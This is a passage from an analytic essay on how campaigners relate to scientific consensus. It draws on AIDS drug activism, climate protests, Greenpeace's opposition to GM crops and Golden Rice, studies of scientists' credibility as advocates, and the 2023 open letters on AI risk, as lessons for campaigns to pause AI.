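Access outside trials was harder to argue for, because researchers had a serious objection: if anyone could get an experimental drug, people might not volunteer for a study in which they could receive a placebo. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied in 1988 that the restrictions were ruining the studies. He said desperate people were bribing their way in, sharing pills with other participants to reduce their risk of getting only placebo, and dropping out when they discovered they were on placebo. He argued that volunteers would be more likely to follow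 the rules if they had another way to get the drug.

Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, came to share this view. In June 1989 he backed "parallel track", which gave drugs still being tested to people who could not join the trials. Fauci later said that wider access "hasn't hampered anything". He was defending his own decision, but researchers did finish the main trials.

Activists also wanted drugs approved faster. The surest way to test an AIDS drug was to see whether fewer people fell ill or died, which could take years. Activists proposed using a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The obvious candidate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. But a drug can improve a marker without helping the patient. An FDA official pointed to heart drugs that had improved the accepted markers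 but tripled the risk of sudden death.

The FDA's advisers nevertheless accepted CD4 counts as evidence in February 1991, and the agency licensed ddI that year. In 1992 it created "accelerated approval", which lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on a marker but requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards.

### Early AZT and the Concorde trial

In 1989 American researchers stopped a trial of AZT in people who had HIV but no symptoms. Each group had about 500 people. After an average of a little over a year, 33 people on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 on the lower dose of AZT. The government soon recommended the drug to everyone with a CD4 count below 500. Project Inform wrote that the only real question left was whether people with higher counts should take it too.

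Researchers in Britain, Ireland and France thought the question was still open and carried on with a similar trial called Concorde. In April 1993 they reported that 92% of the people who started AZT immediately were alive after three years, compared with 93% of those who waited until they had symptoms. The early group had higher CD4 counts but did not live longer or stay well longer. These results weakened the case for early treatment and for relying on CD4 counts, the marker that activists had fought to establish.

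Defenders of AZT had two reasonable objections to Concorde. The dose was twice what doctors were using by 1993, and 282 of the 872 people assigned to wait had started AZT before falling ill. The analysis still counted them as people who had waited, which makes any real difference between the groups look smaller but should not hide a large one completely. Concorde could have missed a small gain in survival, but was unlikely to have missed one as large as people had hoped for.

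The activists who had promoted early AZT shared this mistake with most American experts, but the British journal *The Lancet* had urged doctors to be cautious in 1990. An American patient who deferred to official guidelines would therefore have taken the drug early, while a British patient following *The Lancet* might well have waited.

That June, at a conference in Berlin, the researcher Margaret Fischl presented a trial of AZT combined with another drug, ddC. Among people on the combination, 39% had become seriously ill or died, compared with 42% on AZT alone and 43% on ddC alone. The differences were not significant, but Fischl emphasised an apparent benefit among patients who had started with higher CD4 counts. Members of the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which had split from ACT UP in New York, accused her from the floor of searching for a subgroup that would make the study look like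 a success. Activists who had once opposed strict trials were now defending statistical rules against a trial's lead researcher. Fischl's team replied that they had chosen the subgroups before seeing the main results, but Ellenberg still praised the activists for being suspicious.

### The 1994 dispute over saquinavir

Disappointment with AZT split the movement. In 1994 the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche prepared to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, one of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. In a six-month trial, virus levels had fallen moderately and CD4 counts had risen by 25 to 50, according to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. TAG, whose leaders had championed accelerated approval, asked the FDA not to invite an application yet. TAG co-founder Peter Staley recalled in POZ that no AIDS activist had ever said "not so fast" about a drug before.

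TAG wanted a trial of 18,000 people lasting two to five years, as Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported. Mike Barr's *POZ Insider* column (1994) reported that one of TAG's concerns was that Roche had not established the best dose.

The group had come to regret how activists and regulators had handled ddI. About 16,000 people had taken it outside trials while researchers spent three years finding out whether it worked. In *Access Versus Answers*, TAG argued that a much larger trial would have taken six months. The reasoning about speed is sound, because a trial that counts deaths or illnesses can finish once enough have occurred. With six times as many participants, that takes roughly a sixth of the time. But a longer trial can reveal whether a benefit fades, as AZT's had.

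Project Inform and many other groups were appalled. They feared losing access to the most promising drugs in years, and Project Inform circulated a statement supporting accelerated approval, which activists around the country signed. Lein, who by then worked at Project Inform, said that the New Yorkers talked to each other while she answered calls from people who wanted treatment. TAG's members, many of whom had HIV, replied that they wanted "access and answers" and had proposed giving saquinavir to people outside the trial as well.

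Activists now had enough influence that their quarrel affected the regulator. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the FDA had reopened the debate over fast approval in response to the split. More than forty groups gave their views at a hearing that September, and the FDA kept the policy. *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir* (Harrington, 1995) lists TAG's conditions for supporting a protease inhibitor, including an acceptable safety record and trials, already well under way, that were likely to show whether the drug prolonged life. POZ reported that the two camps later signed a joint petition asking Roche to provide the drug outside trials. TAG eventually supported approval, and the FDA licensed saquinavir in December 1995, according to the group's *Giving Away the Farm*.

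Each side was partly right. TAG had good reason to worry about the dose, since patients absorbed very little of the drug from the original capsule, and Roche brought out a better one in 1997. TAG was also right that a trial could measure survival quickly. A study of a rival protease inhibitor, ritonavir, in 1,090 patients found within a year that 4.8% of those taking it had died, compared with 8.4% on placebo. But TAG's opponents were right that waiting could have been disastrous. A five-year trial that began in 1995 would not have reported until 2000, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell by more than 40% between 1996 and 1997, largely because of combinations that included the new drugs.

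### South Africa, where activists defended the consensus

South African activists had the opposite problem, because their government rejected the science. President Thabo Mbeki publicly questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and in 2000 he appointed an advisory panel that included Peter Duesberg, an American molecular biologist who denied that it does. Mbeki had told parliament in 1999 that AZT was dangerously toxic. American researchers had shown in 1994 that giving AZT to pregnant women with HIV cut the share of babies infected from about a quarter to 8%.

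The Treatment Action Campaign, which Zackie Achmat and others founded in 1998, sided with the researchers. It taught its members how HIV and the drugs worked, partly with help from American activists, so many of them could explain the consensus as well as repeat it. The group accepted the established facts but was still confrontational about policy. It fought drug companies over prices, broke the law in protests, and took the government to court for restricting nevirapine, a cheap drug that protects babies from HIV during birth, to a few pilot sites. The Constitutional Court ruled for the campaigners in 2002, and the government agreed to a national treatment programme the following year.

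Chigwedere and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, calculated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. They compared the number of people treated with the number the government could feasibly have treated, which they judged partly by what neighbouring countries achieved. They also estimated that 35,000 babies were born with HIV infections that could have been prevented. Any such estimate depends on how fast the programme could have grown. But Nattrass (2008), in *AIDS and the Scientific Governance of Medicine in Post-Apartheid South Africa*, reached a similar figure of 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007, using the faster progress of one province, the Western Cape, as a benchmark.

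Mbeki, too, had read about the subject and refused to defer to the experts. He even had a scientist on his side who passed Alvin Goldman's test of credentials. So the lesson of ACT UP's success can't just be to learn the science and think for yourself.

### Values, design and biology

What ACT UP and Mbeki were each disputing matters a great deal. Many of ACT UP's best challenges concerned values, such as how much risk a dying person should be free to accept in taking a drug that could be useless or harmful. Others concerned trial design, where patients had useful knowledge of their own. Whether people would stick to a protocol was a factual question, but people with AIDS were better placed to answer it than the researchers who wrote the protocols.

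Activists had no such advantage on biology. They could not tell from experience whether early AZT prolonged life, or whether a rise in CD4 cells meant that a drug was working. In a 1992 report on federal AIDS research, Harrington and his colleague Gregg Gonsalves traced activists' expertise in clinical trials to "lived experience" and conceded that most activists could not claim the same for basic science. Mbeki's challenge was entirely about biology, and on a point researchers had already settled.

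Fast approval involved both kinds of question. Deciding whether to license a drug on CD4 counts requires judging how often the counts mislead, which is a question of biology, and whether approving a useless drug is worse than delaying a useful one, which is a value judgement. David Barr addressed the second question in 1991, saying that fast approval might turn out to be a mistake but that the alternative was no treatment.

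Both sides could discover their errors because trials kept producing results. Researchers had feared that access outside trials would leave them without volunteers, but it didn't. Activists had trusted CD4 counts, which proved right about ddI in 1992 but wrong about early AZT a year later. Epstein cautions that results still have to be interpreted, and many doctors read the Concorde trial as confirming what they already believed. Still, the number of patients starting AZT in Ontario fell by 45% in the months after the trial's first report.

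In 2015, an international trial called START found that immediate treatment with modern combinations of drugs protects people with HIV who still have healthy immune systems. The activists who in 1989 had recommended early treatment with AZT were right about the timing but wrong about the drug.

AI campaigners can also learn the vocabulary and take sides in existing disputes among researchers. But AI companies do not need campaigners as volunteers, and no trial can show who is right about extinction.

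## Climate and genetically modified crops: campaigning with and against a consensus

Nobody can run a trial on the Earth's climate either, but climate campaigners can draw on researchers who agree on the main facts, and AI campaigners cannot. Some climate campaigners reported that agreement accurately and others exaggerated it. Greenpeace relies on the scientific consensus on climate while campaigning against the one on genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly.

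### The school strikes

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, then 15, skipped school to sit outside the Swedish parliament with a sign announcing a school strike for the climate. By March 2019, more than two million students in 135 countries were demonstrating, according to the World Economic Forum's *Greta* (2019). That September she appeared before the US Congress and, instead of prepared remarks, submitted a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In *Testimony of Greta Thunberg*, Thunberg (2019) wrote, "I want you to listen to the scientists," and then asked the members to take action.

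Greta Thunberg deferred to climate researchers on the facts but said almost nothing about which policies to adopt. She chose to strike from school without their guidance, since no finding in climate science implies that students should do so.

In April 2019 *Science* printed *Concerns of young protesters are justified*, a letter in which Hagedorn, Kalmus and colleagues (2019) said the climate strikers' worries were supported by "the best available science". They cited the IPCC's finding that halving carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 and reaching net zero by 2050 would give a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. They also recommended carbon prices and an end to subsidies for polluting products, and wrote that rich countries have an "ethical responsibility" to cut emissions faster.

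The 22 authors had the most authority on the first of these points. Climate scientists can estimate how a given cut in emissions would affect temperatures, but whether a 50% chance is good enough and who should pay for the cuts are partly moral questions. A striker who accepted the whole letter on trust would have deferred on policy and ethics as well as facts.

Researchers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland had already published a similar statement, which about 26,800 scientists and scholars signed. The researchers listed the evidence for each of the strikers' claims. *The concerns of the young protesters are justified* (Hagedorn and Mattauch, 2019) describes the difficulty this caused for people who felt both a duty to stay politically neutral and a duty to warn. Checking a campaign's facts is a fairly good way to meet both duties, because the researchers vouch for particular statements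 and not for whatever the campaign does next.

The strikers reached people whom the scientists had not. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist whose work helped establish the idea of net zero, wrote them an open letter during the 2021 climate summit (Allen, 2021, *COP26*). He told them that they seemed to have had more impact in a couple of years than he had managed in three decades. His remark was generous and doesn't measure their impact, but he had little reason to flatter them.

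### The twelve-year deadline

Allen had also told the movement that its favourite slogan, a twelve-year deadline, was wrong. The IPCC's 2018 report estimated that at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052. It also found that emissions would have to fall by about 45% by 2030 to keep warming below 1.5°C. Newspapers and campaigners turned these findings into the deadline. Thunberg said at Davos in January 2019 that, according to the IPCC, humanity was "less than 12 years away from not being able to undo our mistakes".

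The IPCC had not found that there were "12 years to climate breakdown". In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, Allen (2019), who helped write the IPCC's report, supported the strikes but complained that the slogan left it unclear whether chaos would begin after twelve years or whether people had twelve years to prevent it. He considered both versions misleading.

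Warming had just passed 1°C and was rising by a little over 0.2°C a decade, so Allen calculated that it would reach 1.5°C in about 2040. If warming was already 1.2°C and rising by 0.25°C a decade, which was within the range of uncertainty, the remaining 0.3°C would take 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2 decades, or twelve years. So 2030 was the early end of the range of dates for reaching 1.5°C. Damage increases with warming, but nothing sudden happens at that temperature. Allen wrote that the IPCC draws no boundary there "beyond which lie climate dragons".

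The date has held up better than Allen's best estimate. An annual update led by the climate scientist Piers Forster put human-caused warming at 1.36°C in 2024, rising by 0.27°C a decade, which would take it past 1.5°C around 2030. But anyone who believed the slogan's prediction of irreversible catastrophe may conclude in 2031 that the scientists raised a false alarm, or that it is too late to act.

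Thunberg's mistake is a risk of the connector model, in which campaigners pass on researchers' judgement. She thought she was deferring to researchers, but the version of the finding she had picked up left out its conditions. She could have avoided the mistake by asking one of the report's authors to check the sentence, as the German-speaking researchers later checked the strikers' other claims.

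### Extinction Rebellion and the death tolls

Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, made "tell the truth" its first demand of the government. In April 2019 its members blocked roads and bridges in central London for over a week, and police arrested more than a thousand of them. That August its co-founder Roger Hallam told the BBC that the science predicted climate change would bring the slaughter and starvation of six billion people this century. Climate Feedback, a group that asks scientists to check claims in the media, found no support for the number.

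The figure of six billion deaths was far too high. The World Health Organization estimated that climate change would cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, or five million in total. Six billion deaths over the rest of the century would be about 75 million a year, 300 times as many. The agency counted only a few causes, mainly heat, malaria, diarrhoea and childhood undernutrition, so the true toll could be much higher, but the omitted causes would not raise it to six billion.

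Lynas (2023), a British environmental writer who sympathises with the protesters' aims, asks why five million deaths would not already be enough to justify emergency action. He is right about the ethics. There is no agreed number of deaths above which blocking a road becomes acceptable, so inflating the toll does not strengthen a campaigner's moral case and may lose them the factual argument. The larger number did get on television, as a campaigner might point out, but interviewers also chose to ask about it. When the BBC's Andrew Neil pressed another spokesperson on it that October, she admitted that scientists disputed it.

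Some of the corrections came from inside the movement, where a popular idea was that runaway climate change had already made the collapse of society inevitable. In *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) wrote as members of both Extinction Rebellion and the scientific community that this idea was wrong and would harm the movement. Scott Archer-Nicholls, an atmospheric scientist, told Physics World that "alarmist misinformation" had partly put him off joining sooner. He joined anyway because he thought the movement would keep growing with or without scientists. He also thought it had shifted the debate more in two weeks than the official discussions he had seen in ten years as a researcher.

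The exaggeration plainly didn't stop politicians from acting. Parliament declared a climate emergency days after the April protests and wrote a 2050 net-zero target into law in June. But there is little reason to credit the exaggeration with the target. In October 2018, after the IPCC report but before Extinction Rebellion had blocked any bridges, ministers had asked their official advisers about a net-zero date. Parliament then adopted the advisers' date of 2050 rather than the protesters' date of 2025. The clearest harm, which Archer-Nicholls described, was that bad numbers discouraged the scientists who could have corrected them.

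### Greenpeace and Golden Rice

In the 1990s Lynas helped destroy trial plots of GM crops. He apologised in a 2013 speech to British farmers, explaining that he had come to see a contradiction in defending the consensus on climate while ignoring the one on GM food.

By one measure, the scientific consensus on climate change and the one on the safety of genetically modified (GM) foods were equally strong. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 87% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said that human activity was the main cause of climate change, and 88% said that GM foods were safe to eat. The members came from every discipline, and agreement on climate change is higher among climate specialists. Still, anyone who treats the first figure as a reason to believe should give the second some weight too.

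The most thorough review came from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine in 2016. A committee of 20 experts considered about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. The committee compared rates of cancer, obesity and other conditions in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no differences that pointed to GM food as a cause. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems.

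The committee did not endorse everything the industry had promised. It saw no sign that GM crops had sped up the growth of American crop yields, and it found that weeds resistant to glyphosate, a herbicide farmers spray on many GM fields, had become a major agricultural problem. A critic of GM farming could have quoted these findings accurately and made a respectable case for tighter rules on how farmers use the crops. The consensus covered whether the crops were safe to eat, so much about policy was still open to argument.

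Greenpeace opposes releasing any GM crop into the environment, including Golden Rice, which companies had little prospect of profiting from. The rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of the vitamin blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight. When scientists announced the rice in 2000, Greenpeace calculated that an adult would need to eat about nine kilograms of cooked rice a day to get enough vitamin A. The criticism was fair, because that early version contained very little beta-carotene. In 2005 researchers produced a version with up to 23 times as much, but Greenpeace continued to oppose the rice.

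In June 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates signed an open letter calling on Greenpeace to abandon its campaign against GM crops, and Golden Rice in particular. They asked how many poor people must die "before we consider this a 'crime against humanity'". The signatories included physicists, chemists and economists with no special knowledge of rice or malnutrition, so their signatures were weaker evidence than their number suggests. The National Academies' review, which few people have read, was much better evidence.

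Greenpeace replied that it was not blocking anything. Its campaigner Wilhelmina Pelegrina said that Golden Rice had failed after more than twenty years of research, that nobody had proved it would reduce vitamin A deficiency, and that companies were promoting it to win approval for more profitable crops. She said the money would be better spent on varied diets.

Part of this reply was accurate. The International Rice Research Institute, which was developing Golden Rice, had itself said that nobody yet knew whether eating it daily would improve vitamin A levels in people with a deficiency. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover concluded in 2016 that poor yields in test plots had held the rice back more than activists had. Greenpeace had also revealed in 2012 that American and Chinese researchers had fed Golden Rice to children in China. The researchers had not properly told the parents that it was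 genetically modified, and a journal later retracted the study on ethical grounds.

Greenpeace later helped block Golden Rice, contrary to the claim that it was blocking nothing. Regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had judged the rice safe to eat by 2018, and in 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing. Greenpeace joined a local farmers' network and others in asking the courts to intervene. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a GM eggplant, and ordered the government to stop growing them commercially until it had shown they were safe.

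The judges relied on the precautionary principle, which under Philippine rules applies when there is no full scientific certainty about a threat to health or the environment. Scientists are almost never fully certain, and a few will dispute nearly any finding. A court that waits for all of them to agree can block a crop indefinitely, whatever the studies show.

### What Greenpeace paid for its opposition, and what it won

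Greenpeace lost the respect of many scientists and some of its own people. Stephen Tindale, a former director of Greenpeace UK, said in 2015 that green groups risked appearing to put ideology ahead of humanitarian need. When Greenpeace told its opponents to respect the science on climate, they could also easily reply that it ignored the science on genetically modified crops.

It is less clear that the wider public minded. In the Pew survey, only 37% of American adults thought GM food was safe, compared with 88% of the scientists. A campaign can contradict researchers without losing much support if most of its audience already agrees with it. Greenpeace could manage without the researchers on GM food, but it needed them on climate because it was asking the public to accept something costly that many people doubted.

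The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops won a great deal in Europe. An Astral Codex Ten essay about whether to slow AI lists the European Union's "ban on GMO" among the rules that have effectively stopped an industry. That description is close to true for farming, although the EU has no outright ban and imports large amounts of GM animal feed. Governments halted new approvals from the late 1990s until 2004. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban cultivation on their territory, and more than half did so that year. European farmers grow one GM crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

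A pause campaigner might find it encouraging that a campaign can defeat a scientific consensus, but winning in court doesn't show that the campaign was right about safety. The people harmed by any mistake were mostly not Greenpeace's supporters. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay of Golden Rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over the previous decade. They assumed that farmers could have planted it from the early 2000s, when the useful version did not yet exist, so their estimate is probably much too high for those years. Even a tenth of that loss would be terrible if the alarm about safety was false.

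### Whether campaigning costs scientists their credibility

Scientists who work with campaigners worry about their own reputations. *Advocacy* (2025), which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear of losing it with colleagues. Researchers have tested several times whether the public does stop believing such scientists.

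In a 2014 experiment, published in 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. In some versions he only reported new evidence, and in others he called for action in general or for a specific policy. Wilson kept his credibility when he urged action on climate change, and even when he argued for limits on emissions from coal power stations, a member of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. He lost some only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

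People therefore seemed to react more to the policy than to a scientist recommending one. But the test was mild. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* points out that it did not cover opinion articles, rallies or civil disobedience. The geographer Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned scientists not to take the study as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

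Later experiments fit the same pattern. In *Controversy matters*, by Beall, Myers and colleagues, a scientist who suggested education campaigns gained credibility, but the gain disappeared when the scientist recommended regulation. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, by van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), gave 996 people in the Netherlands an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers rated the author slightly more credible when he told them to get rid of their tiles than when he only described the benefits. Even for this uncontroversial cause, readers who cared little about climate change tended to react less favourably to the advocate.

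Two recent American studies of scientists who protest have conflicting results. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 people one of three versions of a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In the first, only ordinary citizens protested; in the second, a scientist endorsed their protest; in the third, the scientist joined it. Trust in environmental scientists was the same across all three groups, and people found the scientist no less credible for joining the protest than for only endorsing it.

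*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) did find that protest can reduce a scientist's credibility. In the first experiment, 491 participants each read two profiles. They rated a scientist who attended rallies as slightly less competent than one who gave public talks (5.44 against 5.65 out of 7), but agreed with both about equally. In the second experiment, 636 people compared a scientist arrested for blocking a railway with one who taught and organised lectures. They rated the credibility of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.7 out of 10 and the other's at 8.2, and they also trusted the arrested scientist's field a little less.

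The studies' designs explain some of the disagreement. Thürmer and colleagues had each person judge an activist and a non-activist one after the other, which encourages a comparison that newspaper readers would seldom make. In their first experiment, the activist also said that there was no strong divide between the research and the activism, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Some participants may have rated the activist lower because of that statement rather than the rallies. But Dablander and colleagues never compared their protester with a scientist who stayed out of the matter, so they could have missed a loss that begins as soon as a scientist takes sides.

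A researcher can probably warn the public and support action in general terms with little or no loss of credibility. Backing a specific, disputed measure is riskier, and getting arrested for it is riskier still, especially among people who already distrusted scientists. This evidence all comes from climate studies. If an AI researcher endorsed a pause, the public might react as it did to Wilson's support for coal limits or as it did to his support for nuclear power stations, depending on how people already feel about a pause.

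### Telling people that scientists agree

Campaigners usually hope that people who learn what scientists think will support the policy. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 10,527 people. A third read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another third read the same statement and were also told that 88% agree it is a crisis. The rest read an unrelated message.

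Before reading anything, participants guessed on average that about 85% of scientists agreed. The 97% message raised these estimates by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who read it gave a higher figure than about 68% of those who hadn't. It had much smaller effects on participants' own belief that people are causing climate change (0.10) and on their worry (0.05). Its effect on support for public action (0.02) was too small to distinguish from zero.

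| What the 97% message changed | Effect in standard deviations | Share of the comparison group below the average reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The team recruited participants through social media. They were better educated than average and many already accepted the science, so the message had less room to change their views than it might elsewhere. It worked best on people who began with the lowest estimates, including many on the political right. Some earlier American studies did find an increase in support for action, and hearing the message for years may affect people differently from reading it once. But the experiments on advocacy also found little effect on what people wanted done. Reading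 about a protesting scientist, in Dablander and colleagues' experiment, did not make people any less favourable to oil drilling. Reading about a gardening professor, in van Sebille and colleagues' experiment, did not make more people feel called to act.

Adding the 88% figure had no further effect. The team suggests two possible reasons. People had already guessed 84%, so there was little to correct, and 88% may leave enough visible disagreement to weaken the message. PauseAI's statistic is similar in size, with 86% of AI researchers considering the control problem real and important, and that is a weaker statement than "this is a crisis". People may still learn something from it if they would have guessed a much lower number. It probably won't persuade many of them to support a pause, so campaigners will have to argue for that directly.

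### Campaigning before the scientists agree

The critic who compared AI protests to an Extinction Rebellion demonstration in the mid-nineteenth century raised a serious objection but chose a poor example. In 1859 John Tyndall had only just begun measuring how gases absorb heat, and hardly anyone had considered whether burning coal might warm the planet. Today many AI researchers have considered whether AI could cause human extinction, and a large share of them take the possibility seriously. The late 1980s, when climate scientists were worried but divided, are a better comparison.

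Defenders of AI campaigns reply that the climate movement didn't wait for a consensus either. The IPCC's successive reports make it possible to check.

| IPCC report | Whether people were causing the warming | Campaigns and politics around that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | Possibly, but natural variation could explain it | Environmental groups form the Climate Action Network (1989); governments sign the UN climate treaty (1992) |
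| 1995 | The evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" | Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
| 2001 | Likely responsible for most recent warming (at least 66%) | The United States rejects Kyoto (2001) |
| 2007 | Very likely (at least 90%) | British activists set up protest camps at power stations and Heathrow airport (from 2006) |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (at least 95%) | Mass march in New York (2014); Paris Agreement (2015) |
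| 2021 | Unequivocal | School strikes and Extinction Rebellion (from 2018) |

The reply is correct about lobbying and treaties. Environmental groups were pressing for emissions cuts by 1989, and governments signed a treaty in 1992, when the IPCC still expected unmistakable evidence of human influence to be a decade or more away. Under the treaty, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone action, the principle the Philippine court later applied to rice. Anyone who thinks a campaign must wait for consensus has to say that these groups and governments acted too early.

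The record gives much less support to protest on the model of Extinction Rebellion. Large-scale civil disobedience over climate came mostly after scientists had settled the main question. This doesn't prove that earlier protests would have failed, and people also protested because decades of quieter work had not brought emissions down. But the climate movement's precedent for early action is its lobbying, which was closer to ControlAI's briefings than to a blockade.

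Climate scientists in 1990 agreed on more than AI researchers do now. They were certain that carbon dioxide traps heat and that its concentration was rising. Since 1979 they had estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by roughly 1.5 to 4.5°C. They disagreed about how much warming would occur, how soon, and whether it was already detectable. AI researchers still disagree about the mechanism by which AI would cause harm.

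AI campaigners have a good argument for not waiting for a consensus. The IPCC reached 95% confidence 21 years after the 1992 treaty, and the climate changed slowly enough that governments could still do something useful by then. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years, a campaign that waited as long for agreement would start too late. This argument for acting under uncertainty works only to the extent that the danger might be that close, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

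An Astral Codex Ten essay argues against copying the climate movement because shaming AI companies would most harm the ones that can be shamed and let rivals that care less about safety take the lead. This objection is unrelated to consensus, and it is a reasonable worry about boycotts and insults. It applies less to a law or treaty that binds every company, though the essay expresses doubt that China would join one.

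The main weakness of the climate precedent is that people chose it after learning how the science turned out. Greenpeace campaigned on climate and against GM crops before scientists agreed about either. In 1996 its activists tried to keep the first shipments of American GM soya out of Europe, when people had barely begun eating it and caution was easy to defend. Greenpeace kept both positions over the next twenty years, as the evidence increasingly supported its view on climate and contradicted its view on GM food.

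The leaders of an AI campaign that starts now can't know whether it will resemble the climate campaign or the one against genetically modified crops. They could say in advance what evidence would convince them that the danger was small, and whether they would then tell their supporters. PauseAI's promise to swap the pause for a better policy doesn't cover this, because it concerns which policy to support, whereas Greenpeace was wrong about a question of fact.

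## Open letters on AI: organisers who connect researchers with the public

Since 2023, organisers have gathered the signatures of researchers and other prominent people for four public texts on AI, the best-known uses of the connector model in the field. In one of them, from October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence that would last until the public wanted the technology and scientists broadly agreed it was safe. The organisers relied on the signatories' authority, but they chose the wording, the timing and whom to ask.

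Sociologists call a go-between of this sort a broker. Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez gave the standard definition in *Structures of Mediation* (1989), where a broker has ties to two parties who have none to each other. A "representative" is a broker from the group whose message it carries, while a "liaison" belongs to neither side. The Center for AI Safety does its own technical research, so it is mostly a representative. That makes it less likely than an outside campaigner to misstate a technical claim, but more likely to have a side in researchers' disputes.

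### Letters before 2023

AI researchers were organising open letters long before ChatGPT. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) treats them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy goal. In July 2015 they published a letter about weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves, and about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the time Belfield wrote. He credits the wider campaign with putting the subject on the international agenda, though it had not won a ban.

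Smaller groups got quicker results. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a research centre's links with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The same month, 3,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. In both cases the signatories could withhold their work. Belfield attributes much of the community's success to this bargaining power, but researchers with nothing to withhold have to rely on persuasion.

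Experts persuade governments more easily when they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers were fairly united in 2020 but was unsure this would last. By 2023 they were attacking one another's open letters in public.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Anyone could add a name on the website, and pranksters added Yann LeCun, who disagreed with the premise.

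The most instructive objection to the letter concerned its first footnote. The footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, to support the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. But the paper disputes the premise of that claim. It is about the costs and biases of large language models, and it warns that people mistake fluent text for understanding.

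Bender, Gebru and two co-authors replied within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to concentrate on what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and hiding how their systems were built. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, told Reuters that citing people implies only that they endorse the sentence that cites them. That rule is reasonable, but these authors rejected the sentence too. The institute would probably have learned this if it had emailed any of them beforehand.

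Other people thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. The signatories had different reasons for signing. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories that spring and found that relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction. Many disliked how fast companies were competing, and many never expected a pause.

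No leading lab paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company. The letter did attract enormous press coverage, which may have been what many signatories wanted.

Part of the trouble was that the letter contained so many claims. Suppose that 80% of researchers accept each claim, independently of whether they accept the others. Then 80% could honestly sign a letter with one claim, but only about a third could sign one with five (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). In practice, researchers who accept one claim are more likely to accept the others, so the drop would be smaller, but each added claim would still lose some signatories.

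### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement in May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that listing thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message.

More than 350 people signed the warning at first, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Four of Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Experiments with climate scientists suggest that a general warning like this does little damage to researchers' credibility compared with endorsing a disputed policy.

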